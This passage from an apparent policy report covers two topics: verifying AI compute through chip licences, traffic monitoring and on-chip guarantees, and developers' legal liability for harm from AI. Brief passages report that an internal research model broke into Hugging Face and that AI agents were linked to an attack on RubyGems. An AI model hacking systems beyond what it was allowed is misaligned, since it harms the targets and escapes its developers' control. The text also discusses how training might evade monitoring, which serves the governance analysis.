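Expiring licences have a large advantage over tracking because they eventually make a smuggled chip useless even if nobody finds it. But a fault or cyberattack at the licensing authority could shut down honest owners' chips too. Licences also don't prevent someone from combining many licensed chips in one forbidden run, so the verifier still has to know which chips are working together.

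### Monitoring networks and repeating calculations

Chips that train a model together normally exchange data after every step, often every few seconds. A device on the cables between groups of chips could measure or limit this traffic. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, one full exchange involves sending 2,000 gigabytes. If the link were limited to one gigabyte per second, each exchange would take more than half an hour, making training with an exchange at every step impractically slow.

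Researchers have found ways to exchange data much less often. If each step takes 10 seconds and the groups exchange data only once every 500 steps, the same link adds 2,000 seconds for every 5,000 seconds of calculation. The run takes 40% longer, which a determined developer might accept. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, but bandwidth limits look less reliable than they did a few years ago.

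A data centre's power use and traffic can also indicate what kind of work it is doing. In one test, a program identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But when violations are rare, most alarms would be false even at that accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden and the program errs 5% of the time in either direction, it catches nine or ten of them but also flags about 50 permitted jobs, so an alarm could justify a closer look but not an accusation. The users in the test were also cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested such programs on people trying to disguise their work.

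For that closer look, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose equipment both sides have verified, together with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. An earlier scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggests how the checking could work. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data and code used. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, and the trusted data centre repeats the training for those intervals. The inspectors learn only whether the results match the developer's record, so they never see the model.

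Checking would take little computing. Repeating 0.1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations means 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H100s could finish in about three days. The procedures are still immature, though. Identical calculations on large clusters can give slightly different results, so the two sides would have to agree on how big a mismatch to tolerate. Repeating declared runs also can't reveal undeclared runs, so the scheme would still need inventories and monitors to catch those.

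The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency tried something similar from 1996 to 2002. They built prototypes of instruments that would measure secret nuclear weapons material behind a barrier and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. The two governments never put the system into use. A workable way to protect secrets made agreement possible, but neither government had enough reason to go ahead.

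### Guarantees on the chip and resistance to tampering

Petrie and co-authors have proposed a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor every instruction and all data passing in or out. It could count operations, record which data a developer had used, or show that a certain kind of calculation had not been run. Depending on the rules, it could report a breach or block the job.

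Its main attraction is that governments could change the rules after the chips were sold. A fixed compute limit would allow more capable models as training became more efficient, and replacing millions of chips to update the limit would be impractical. This flexibility should also worry buyers, who would have to trust that nobody would tighten the rules unfairly after delivery.

Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. They say strong physical protection could take several years. It is also unclear how much the second processor would slow the chip, since all the chip's traffic has to pass through it.

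How much protection a chip needs depends on who might tamper with it. A smuggler who wants to resell chips has limited time and money, while a state can keep its own chips in a laboratory for years and assign its best engineers to them. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in ordinary processors, so it would be unwise for a treaty to assume that chips are tamper-proof. Ansari suggests a more modest standard, that tampering should leave traces. Nuclear inspectors already use seals that can't stop anyone from opening a container but show whether someone has. Inspectors still have to come back to check the seals, and the same would be true of chips, so better chips would reduce the number of visits but not eliminate them.

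### How quickly new chips would replace old ones

A mechanism that needs new hardware protects nothing until the new chips are in use. If every new chip carries it, nobody retires an old chip, and the world's installed compute doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months the covered share is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*)

With a doubling time of ten months, coverage reaches 81% after two years. Ten months is probably too long. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubled every seven months. At that rate, coverage reaches 91% after two years.

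| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| 20 months | 34% | 56% | 71% | 81% |

The covered share of compute rises only because total compute grows, since the stock of uncovered chips doesn't shrink. Suppose that stock equals 10 million H100s when the first covered chip goes on sale. Two years later it would supply only 9% of the world's compute, but it could still carry out more than 300 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. If training also becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that at first needed 32,000 of these chips would then need about 3,600, and the old stock could train about 2,800 such models at once.

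Many old chips will fail or become too expensive to run, which the formula doesn't include. But a government that wanted to train a model in secret could keep old chips running. An agreement would therefore have to deal with them separately, by listing and inspecting them, moving them to monitored sites or paying owners to scrap them.

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that every manufacturer takes part. If makers outside the agreement supply 10% of new compute, coverage can never exceed 90%, and it would be 82% after two years at the faster rate. Those makers might well sell to the customers who most want to avoid checks. A treaty that slowed data centre construction would also delay coverage, because old chips would remain a large share of the total for longer.

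Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would first need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that adequate deployment would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight. The formula suggests a faster rollout, with 90% coverage after 23 months at the current growth rate, for a total of about three and a half to six years. A few companies' control of the advanced chip supply would let a few governments impose the mechanism on everyone, but under either estimate that control could end before deployment is complete.

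Separate monitoring devices could avoid much of the delay, since technicians can attach them to data centres full of old chips. Harack and colleagues think this kind of verification is possible within a few years. They pessimistically assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that governments use AI for highly secret work. But their estimate is a judgement about engineering that depends on major investment, and they do not predict that governments will pay for it.

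### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require the simplest of these mechanisms, though to catch smugglers rather than to verify a treaty. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require it, in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026).

Its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a later version in June (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would require the Commerce Department to ensure that every exported AI data-centre chip had a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether the chip had been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. The mechanism could be a location check based on signal delay, a periodic audit, or a statement from a reliable company that it still controls the chips. The department could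 set different requirements for different countries and buyers.

| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department would have to do, or could do | Date if enacted at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish a proposed rule | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms | December 2027 |
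| 2 years | Assess stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to 4 years | Require stronger mechanisms if it considers them appropriate | December 2030 |

The bill has become weaker over time. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) made location verification itself compulsory within a year. The version the committee approved in March required the final rule to include a duty to report suspected diversion or tampering, but under the June text the rule "may include" one. The June text does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to a chip. The department could also waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness and other export powers had failed to solve the problem.

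Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the one-year deadline for requiring the mechanisms was originally 180 days. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her objection to the audits is sound, because a sample of 300 serial numbers is much less informative when the owner knows the date in advance.

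Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026, and supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump wants higher military spending so much that he would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. But unrelated disputes can delay the bill. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version because of disputes over military action against Iran and the level of funding, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

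Chip companies have publicly opposed the act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Trade associations have also argued that the technology needs validation on a global scale first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it. The group says working prototypes already exist on H100s.

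Nvidia has reportedly been more positive in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster had told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

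His account comes from one supporter of the bill, but Nvidia's behaviour has since made it more believable. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses data from servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. It already covers more than 100,000 chips.

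That trial is substantial but still small next to the millions of AI chips in use. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company also plans physical inspections after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. The tool has to run on the customer's servers, and smugglers are unlikely to install it. Its main use may be to let honest companies account for their chips, which leaves investigators with fewer unexplained ones.

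### Privacy, sovereignty and distrust of the supplier

Even a location check could show Nvidia how many chips a company runs at each site. The company may not want that, and an army would certainly object. The June text of the Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to work out how its rules would apply in countries whose laws protect personal data or require companies to keep data at home. Measuring signal delay is among the less intrusive methods because it gives only a rough distance. Reports on what a chip is calculating would reveal much more, so transparency would again conflict with security. Governments could reduce this conflict by keeping ordinary AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors need not go near anything secret.

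China has already shown how an importing state may react to chip tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off, citing calls in Congress for tracking. Nvidia said it did not. The Chinese government had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so its suspicion may have been partly tactical, but Nvidia would find it harder to deny tracking if a law required it.

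An earlier American attempt to build official access into a product also went badly. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held a copy of each key. Foreign customers had little reason to buy it, a researcher found a flaw the following year, and the administration soon abandoned the plan. The comparison is much closer for remote off-switches than for location checks, which don't give anyone access to a customer's data.

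The former congressman writing in Townhall warns that extra requirements could lead foreign customers to avoid American chips. For now, most of them have few good alternatives, since Huawei can't even meet demand in China. Buyers might also accept tracking in return for easier access, and the June text calls for the Commerce Department to recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. This bargain appeals most to countries such as Malaysia, which need a licence today mainly because American officials fear that chips will be resold. It offers little to China, because those officials don't want the chips to go there.

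Expiring licences raise a harder problem of sovereignty, because a country that depended on another government to renew its licences would give that government power over its companies, hospitals and armed forces. Petrie and his co-authors suggest that several governments could approve licences together. If every government had to agree, any one of them could shut down all the others' chips by withholding approval. A majority rule would prevent that, but China would expect America's allies to outvote it. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America. A purely American licence would be useful against smuggling but very hard to make part of a treaty.

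Publishing the design of a security processor would let buyers look for hidden functions, though they would still have to check that the chips they received matched it. Separate monitoring devices are easier to trust, because each side could help build them and take apart randomly chosen ones.

The United States would have to accept the same checks at home. The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips inside the country, where most of the known AI supercomputing capacity is. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but China would hardly agree to a treaty on those terms. The act would allow, but not require, a record of exported chips and their users, which could help future inspectors find chips in other countries. To verify a treaty between the two powers, inspectors would also need each government to provide a similar record of the chips on its own territory.

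## Liability: how the risk of paying for harm changes what developers want

Liability can give developers a reason to want safer models, because it makes them pay for some of the risk they create for other people. Hardware checks could help governments see what developers are doing, but they don't provide that incentive. Liability could therefore help create the condition that companies gain from safety rules, or at least don't lose much. A government can also impose liability without a treaty on any company with assets it can seize.

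### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Tort law lets people sue for harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it. In the United States, it is mostly state law that judges have developed over centuries, and AI companies have no general exemption from it.

The usual ground for a suit is negligence. The victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison between the burden of a precaution, *B*, and the expected loss it would prevent, which is the probability *P* times the size of the loss *L*. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

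*B* < *P* × *L*

For example, suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The test would prevent an expected loss of $5 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, doubts that negligence law will often make AI developers liable. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he points out that the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that deciding not to build the model doesn't count as one. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion but cause outsiders an expected $2 billion of harm, even after the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. The developer would owe nothing under negligence, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, which applies however careful the developer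 was, it would expect a net loss of $1 billion and would hold the model back.

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and carry a large, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Weil argues that courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems the same way. The argument is stronger for training frontier models than for using them, because perhaps ten companies train them while hundreds of millions of people use them.

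Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. If one item left the factory with a fault, the seller is liable however careful it was. If the whole design is at fault, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings the test close to negligence. A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

This body of law doesn't fit the best-known AI accident of 2026 very well. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI attributes the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model it used only internally. Nobody had bought that model, so a plaintiff would more naturally claim negligence, and the case would depend on whether OpenAI had isolated its test well enough.

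### What companies asked for when they feared lawsuits

Liability can lead a company to take more care, since each accident it prevents saves it money. It can also lead the company to prefer regulation, because an executive can budget for a known rule but can't predict a jury's award, and the rule applies to competitors too. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to DuPont's change of position on CFCs, though there is little evidence that it did.

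Developers' preference for regulation is less dependable than it seems. An American company that obeys a safety rule can usually still be sued, so the rule alone doesn't remove the uncertainty about liability. A limit on liability does, but a legislature can grant one without requiring any safety measures in return. Three American laws show how differently the exchange of limited liability for safety measures can turn out.

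In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage, but insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant. Reactor makers and electricity companies said they could not go ahead. Federal licensing already imposed safety rules, and the companies mainly demanded protection from ruin. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the estimated property damage.

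Congress meant the nuclear law to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. It improved the terms in 1975 by requiring reactor operators to share the cost of one another's accidents, and the total cover is now about $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another, and its ratings affect what they pay for property insurance. But the accident had also frightened the industry, so shared liability only partly explains why they set up the institute.

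Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers the nuclear system a successful precedent for AI. That system has kept insurance available, but no American accident has come near the liability cap. Three Mile Island cost insurers only about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost Japan roughly $200 billion, more than ten times what the American system could pay today.

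Vaccine makers obtained stronger protection from liability. Between 1978 and 1981, people in the United States filed nine suits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Liability had nearly driven a valuable vaccine off the market, although later research largely failed to confirm that it caused the permanent brain damage alleged in many of the suits.

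The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most injury claims to a special court. Victims there do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and a tax on vaccines has funded more than $5 billion in payments. Parents' groups also won safety rules that require doctors to report suspected injuries and record which batch they used. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the law bars suits claiming that a company should have designed a safer vaccine. Makers therefore lost one financial reason to improve their designs, although regulators can still require improvements.

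Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* was wrecked in Alaska. Shipowners and oil companies had wanted the United States to join an international agreement that would cap liability and override state laws, some of which allowed unlimited claims. Congress refused and instead made tanker owners strictly liable, raised the federal cap from $150 to $1,200 per ton of a ship's size for most large tankers, and let states keep their stricter laws. The Act also required double hulls, which other governments had resisted in the 1970s.

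An owner loses the cap if gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. Similar conditions could work for AI. A developer might get a cap on liability only while it follows an approved safety plan and lets outsiders test its models.

Tankers have spilled far less oil in American waters since the law passed, but the law explains only part of the decline. Large tanker spills worldwide had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine in the 1980s. The law also introduced new liability rules and a requirement for double hulls together, so their effects are hard to separate.

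In each of these cases, companies that feared lawsuits asked mainly for limits on what they might have to pay, not for stricter safety rules. What the public got in return depended on what Congress insisted on. The cases may exaggerate this pattern, since a law about liability attracts lobbying about liability. But at least one AI company has preferred lawsuits to rules. In 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to rely more on liability after a disaster and less on enforcement before one.

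### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

Ordinary damages work poorly against the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $500 million.

Expected harm: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

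Expected payment: 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

The company bears a twentieth of the risk it creates. If a $1 billion precaution would halve the chance of disaster, it would spare the public an expected $5 billion of harm but save the company only $250 million. A company that cares only about its profits would not buy it. Increasing the possible harm beyond $500 billion would not cost the company any more.

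Weil proposes to collect the missing money through smaller accidents. Suppose that the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident, which the company could easily pay for. If a court added punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, they would have to make up an expected gap of $9.5 billion. Since the company would pay them only one time in ten, they would have to reach

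$9.5 billion ÷ 0.1 = $95 billion

or 950 times the harm done in the accident. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the company about $5 billion, the same as it saves everyone else, and the company would buy it.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Chance of $10 trillion disaster | Chance of $100 million accident | Punitive damages needed | Multiple of the accident's harm |
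|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $19 billion | 190 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $95 billion | 950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $950 billion | 9,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | $950 billion | 9,500 |

In the last two rows, the company could not pay the punitive damages either. The proposal therefore works best where small accidents are fairly common and the risk of disaster is low. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the proposal would do little about dangers that give no warning.

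A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large risk untouched. To discourage this, Weil would reduce or increase the award according to how closely the two risks are linked. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he gives the punitive damages due to one victim as

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total loss the company should have expected to pay for. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if halving the expected injury would also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of the same measure over all the injuries victims could sue for.

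In the example, *N* is $9.5 billion, *C*ₚ is $100 million, *C*ₜ is $10 million (10% of $100 million), and the last fraction is 1. That again gives $95 billion. Weil suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done, but here that would be $100 million, and the award would fall to $9.5 billion. Since the chance of an accident is only 10%, an award of that size would close only a tenth of the gap. The jury therefore has to estimate how likely the accident was before it happened.

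Estimating *N* is much harder. Weil would use tests of a model's abilities and tendencies to set a minimum, and have juries choose from the range of estimates a reasonable person could have reached before the accident. Worried and sceptical forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for weeks, and the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. If the experts in a trial disagreed as much, the awards they supported could differ by the same factor.

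American law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make this change. But legislatures can't remove the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, which are based on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In 1996 the court struck down an award of 500 times the plaintiff's loss, and in 2003 it said that few awards above nine times the loss would be acceptable.

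Nine times $100 million is $900 million, less than a hundredth of what Weil's method requires. A plaintiff could argue for more, since in 1993 the court upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme might have caused greater harm. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe.

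*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same constitutional problem and doubts that such an indirect and noisy signal would make developers more careful. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers in advance according to the risk. This avoids waiting for an accident, but officials would still have to quantify the risk. Extinction would also leave no government to pay claims, so the scheme's value would come from the premiums.

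### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that victims can collect compensation even if the driver has no savings. A similar requirement for AI could give insurers the power to block a model's training or release. Under Weil's version, the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous abilities, and a developer could go ahead only if it could persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy.

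This second opinion matters because developers' estimates of risk differ. If five companies could build the same model and each estimates the danger independently, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to build it, and its estimate is probably too low. Trout calls this a winner's curse and expects insurance to reduce it. Insurers could have the same problem, since the most optimistic one will quote the lowest premium. The nuclear industry limits this problem by buying its liability cover from a single pool of insurers.

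Trout proposes making developers strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit. This liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue a developer's suppliers or customers. He expects insurers to model risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. Insurers developed much of this expertise for boilers and reactors, but with AI they have few past losses to learn from, and a frontier laboratory's staff understand its models far better than an underwriter does.

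Most existing business insurance policies were written before anyone had AI agents in mind, and they neither mention nor exclude AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect current policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. Insurers have started to narrow that cover. In 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. But a few specialist insurers now sell policies that cover AI errors.

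The largest developers' insurance cover is tiny compared with the risks in Weil's argument. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A law that required $10 billion of insurance now might stop frontier development because nobody would sell the policy. Some people would welcome that, but legislators would in effect have banned frontier development without openly debating a ban.

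The oil law suggests that such warnings can be exaggerated. The mutual insurers that covered most of the world's tankers refused to issue the guarantees it required, and shipowners predicted chaos when the requirement took effect at the end of 1994. New specialist companies issued the guarantees instead, and oil kept arriving. But those companies could estimate their losses from decades of spills, and AI insurers have no such record.

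### American courts and bills

Courts have begun to apply existing liability rules to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued after the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge let the product liability claim proceed because the app could be a product and the claim concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The company settled that case and several like it in January 2026. A settlement compensates the family but leaves no appeal court ruling for later plaintiffs to rely on.

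In another case, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, the plaintiff sued only the developer, although users typed the requests. She says the company's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexual images. Her claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance (Barnes & Thornburg, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026). Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from suits over their users' posts, probably doesn't protect developers. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) say it is generally accepted that this protection doesn't extend to text or images that a company's own model helps to produce. They consider the 1996 immunity a mistake that Congress should not repeat.

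In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, the largest known payment for harm by an AI developer. American copyright law sets a minimum sum for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much each copy had cost them. Victims of an AI accident have no such minimum and would have to prove their losses.

Congress has passed no AI liability law, though members of both parties have proposed several. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that builds a system only for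 its own use. That wording might cover an internal research model like the one at OpenAI.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft goes further in one respect, because victims would not have to prove that a better design existed if the one at issue was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

The Hugging Face break-in led to narrower proposals on hacking. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This is a form of negligence with harsher penalties. Six days later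 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Senate leaders have discussed a broader duty of care, under which developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could also block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. The senators had published no text by mid-September. The duty's effect on liability would depend on who could enforce it, because a duty that only an agency can enforce gives victims no new right to sue.

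Other proposals would protect people from lawsuits. A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would shield developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their products. In return, PYMNTS reports, developers would have to publish a description of the model and its key design specifications. The bill would not require them to make the model safer. Pearson (2026) instead proposes shielding end users from negligence claims, arguing that the models are too complex and unpredictable for users to judge.

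Companies can also seek protection by contract. Dickinson Wright found that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can't stop an injured outsider from suing the developer, since the outsider never agreed to it, but it may let the developer recover any damages it pays from its customer, who usually has less power to make the model safer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, has published a model bill that would void these clauses for frontier developers.

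Since liability is mostly state law, a federal law that overrides the states could remove it without replacing it. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in 2026, is more limited. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would keep "generally applicable law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so ordinary negligence suits should survive. Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed on 19 November to keep any state AI law that protects people better than the federal one.

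Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI and could veto what they pass, so the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

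### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that a defect in the product injured them, but not that the company was careless.

The directive also helps victims prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is probably right.

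These rules cover only claims by individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company would have to use national law instead. Countries can also let a company escape liability if it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may suit developers of poorly understood models very well. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

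### Delay, proof and disclosure

Lawsuits take years, while frontier developers replace their models several times a year. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989 and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but the Supreme Court did not settle the amount until 2008, when it cut the award to about $500 million. Such delays matter less if a company expects to pay eventually. A statute can create that expectation on the day it passes, but courts can't, as Weil notes, because they decide cases only as they arrive. Even then, a company that expects to transform the economy within five years may give little weight to a judgment fifteen years away.

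Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, in Lawfare, accept that tort law can make developers more careful but give it a "subsidiary" role. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others. Both sides would also use regulation, and they disagree mainly about whether to rely more on it or on liability. Weil's argument depends heavily on legal changes that no legislature has made.

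Proving what caused a harm may be hard even with good law. Independent researchers linked a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a software package registry, to OpenAI's agents partly because some package names contained "oai". A more careful attacker would leave fewer clues, and the developer holds most of the records. If criminals misuse a model, the developer can argue that the criminals alone caused the harm, and they rarely have enough money to compensate anyone. Some damage has no identifiable victim. Weil doubts that anyone could sue successfully over election misinformation, or over a company whose publications helped its rivals to race ahead.

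Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger or talking about it. An internal test showing that a model can hack may later become the plaintiff's best evidence. The Hawley–Murphy bill partly deals with this by covering companies that "had reason to know", so that ignorance is not a complete defence. Legislators could also keep some safety reports out of court. American law already excludes the conclusions of federal air accident investigators, which helps airlines and manufacturers to cooperate with them. Victims would lose useful evidence, so the protection should probably cover only reports to a regulator and leave a company's underlying records available.

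A start-up with $5 million has little to lose from a billion-dollar judgment, so liability alone barely deters it, but compulsory insurance could put it out of business. Requirements that rise with a model's abilities would spare most small companies. Open-weight developers are harder to accommodate, because they can't monitor, repair or recall a model that others have downloaded. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects hobbyists but not necessarily a company that publishes weights to promote its business. The Future of Life Institute would hold the original developer responsible unless someone else had altered the model substantially and in a way the developer could not have foreseen. Since removing a model's safeguards is a common and foreseeable change, this rule would expose publishers of open weights to large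 claims.

Many of those publishers are Chinese, and an American court could do little to a company with no assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments, but China and the United States have no such treaty. Strong liability in one country might also push development to another. Governments are even harder to deter, because the law often protects them from suits and officials pay damages with public money. If a government took over its leading laboratories, as Weil considers possible, the threat of damages would lose most of its effect.

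## Government purchasing, and what has moved the companies so far

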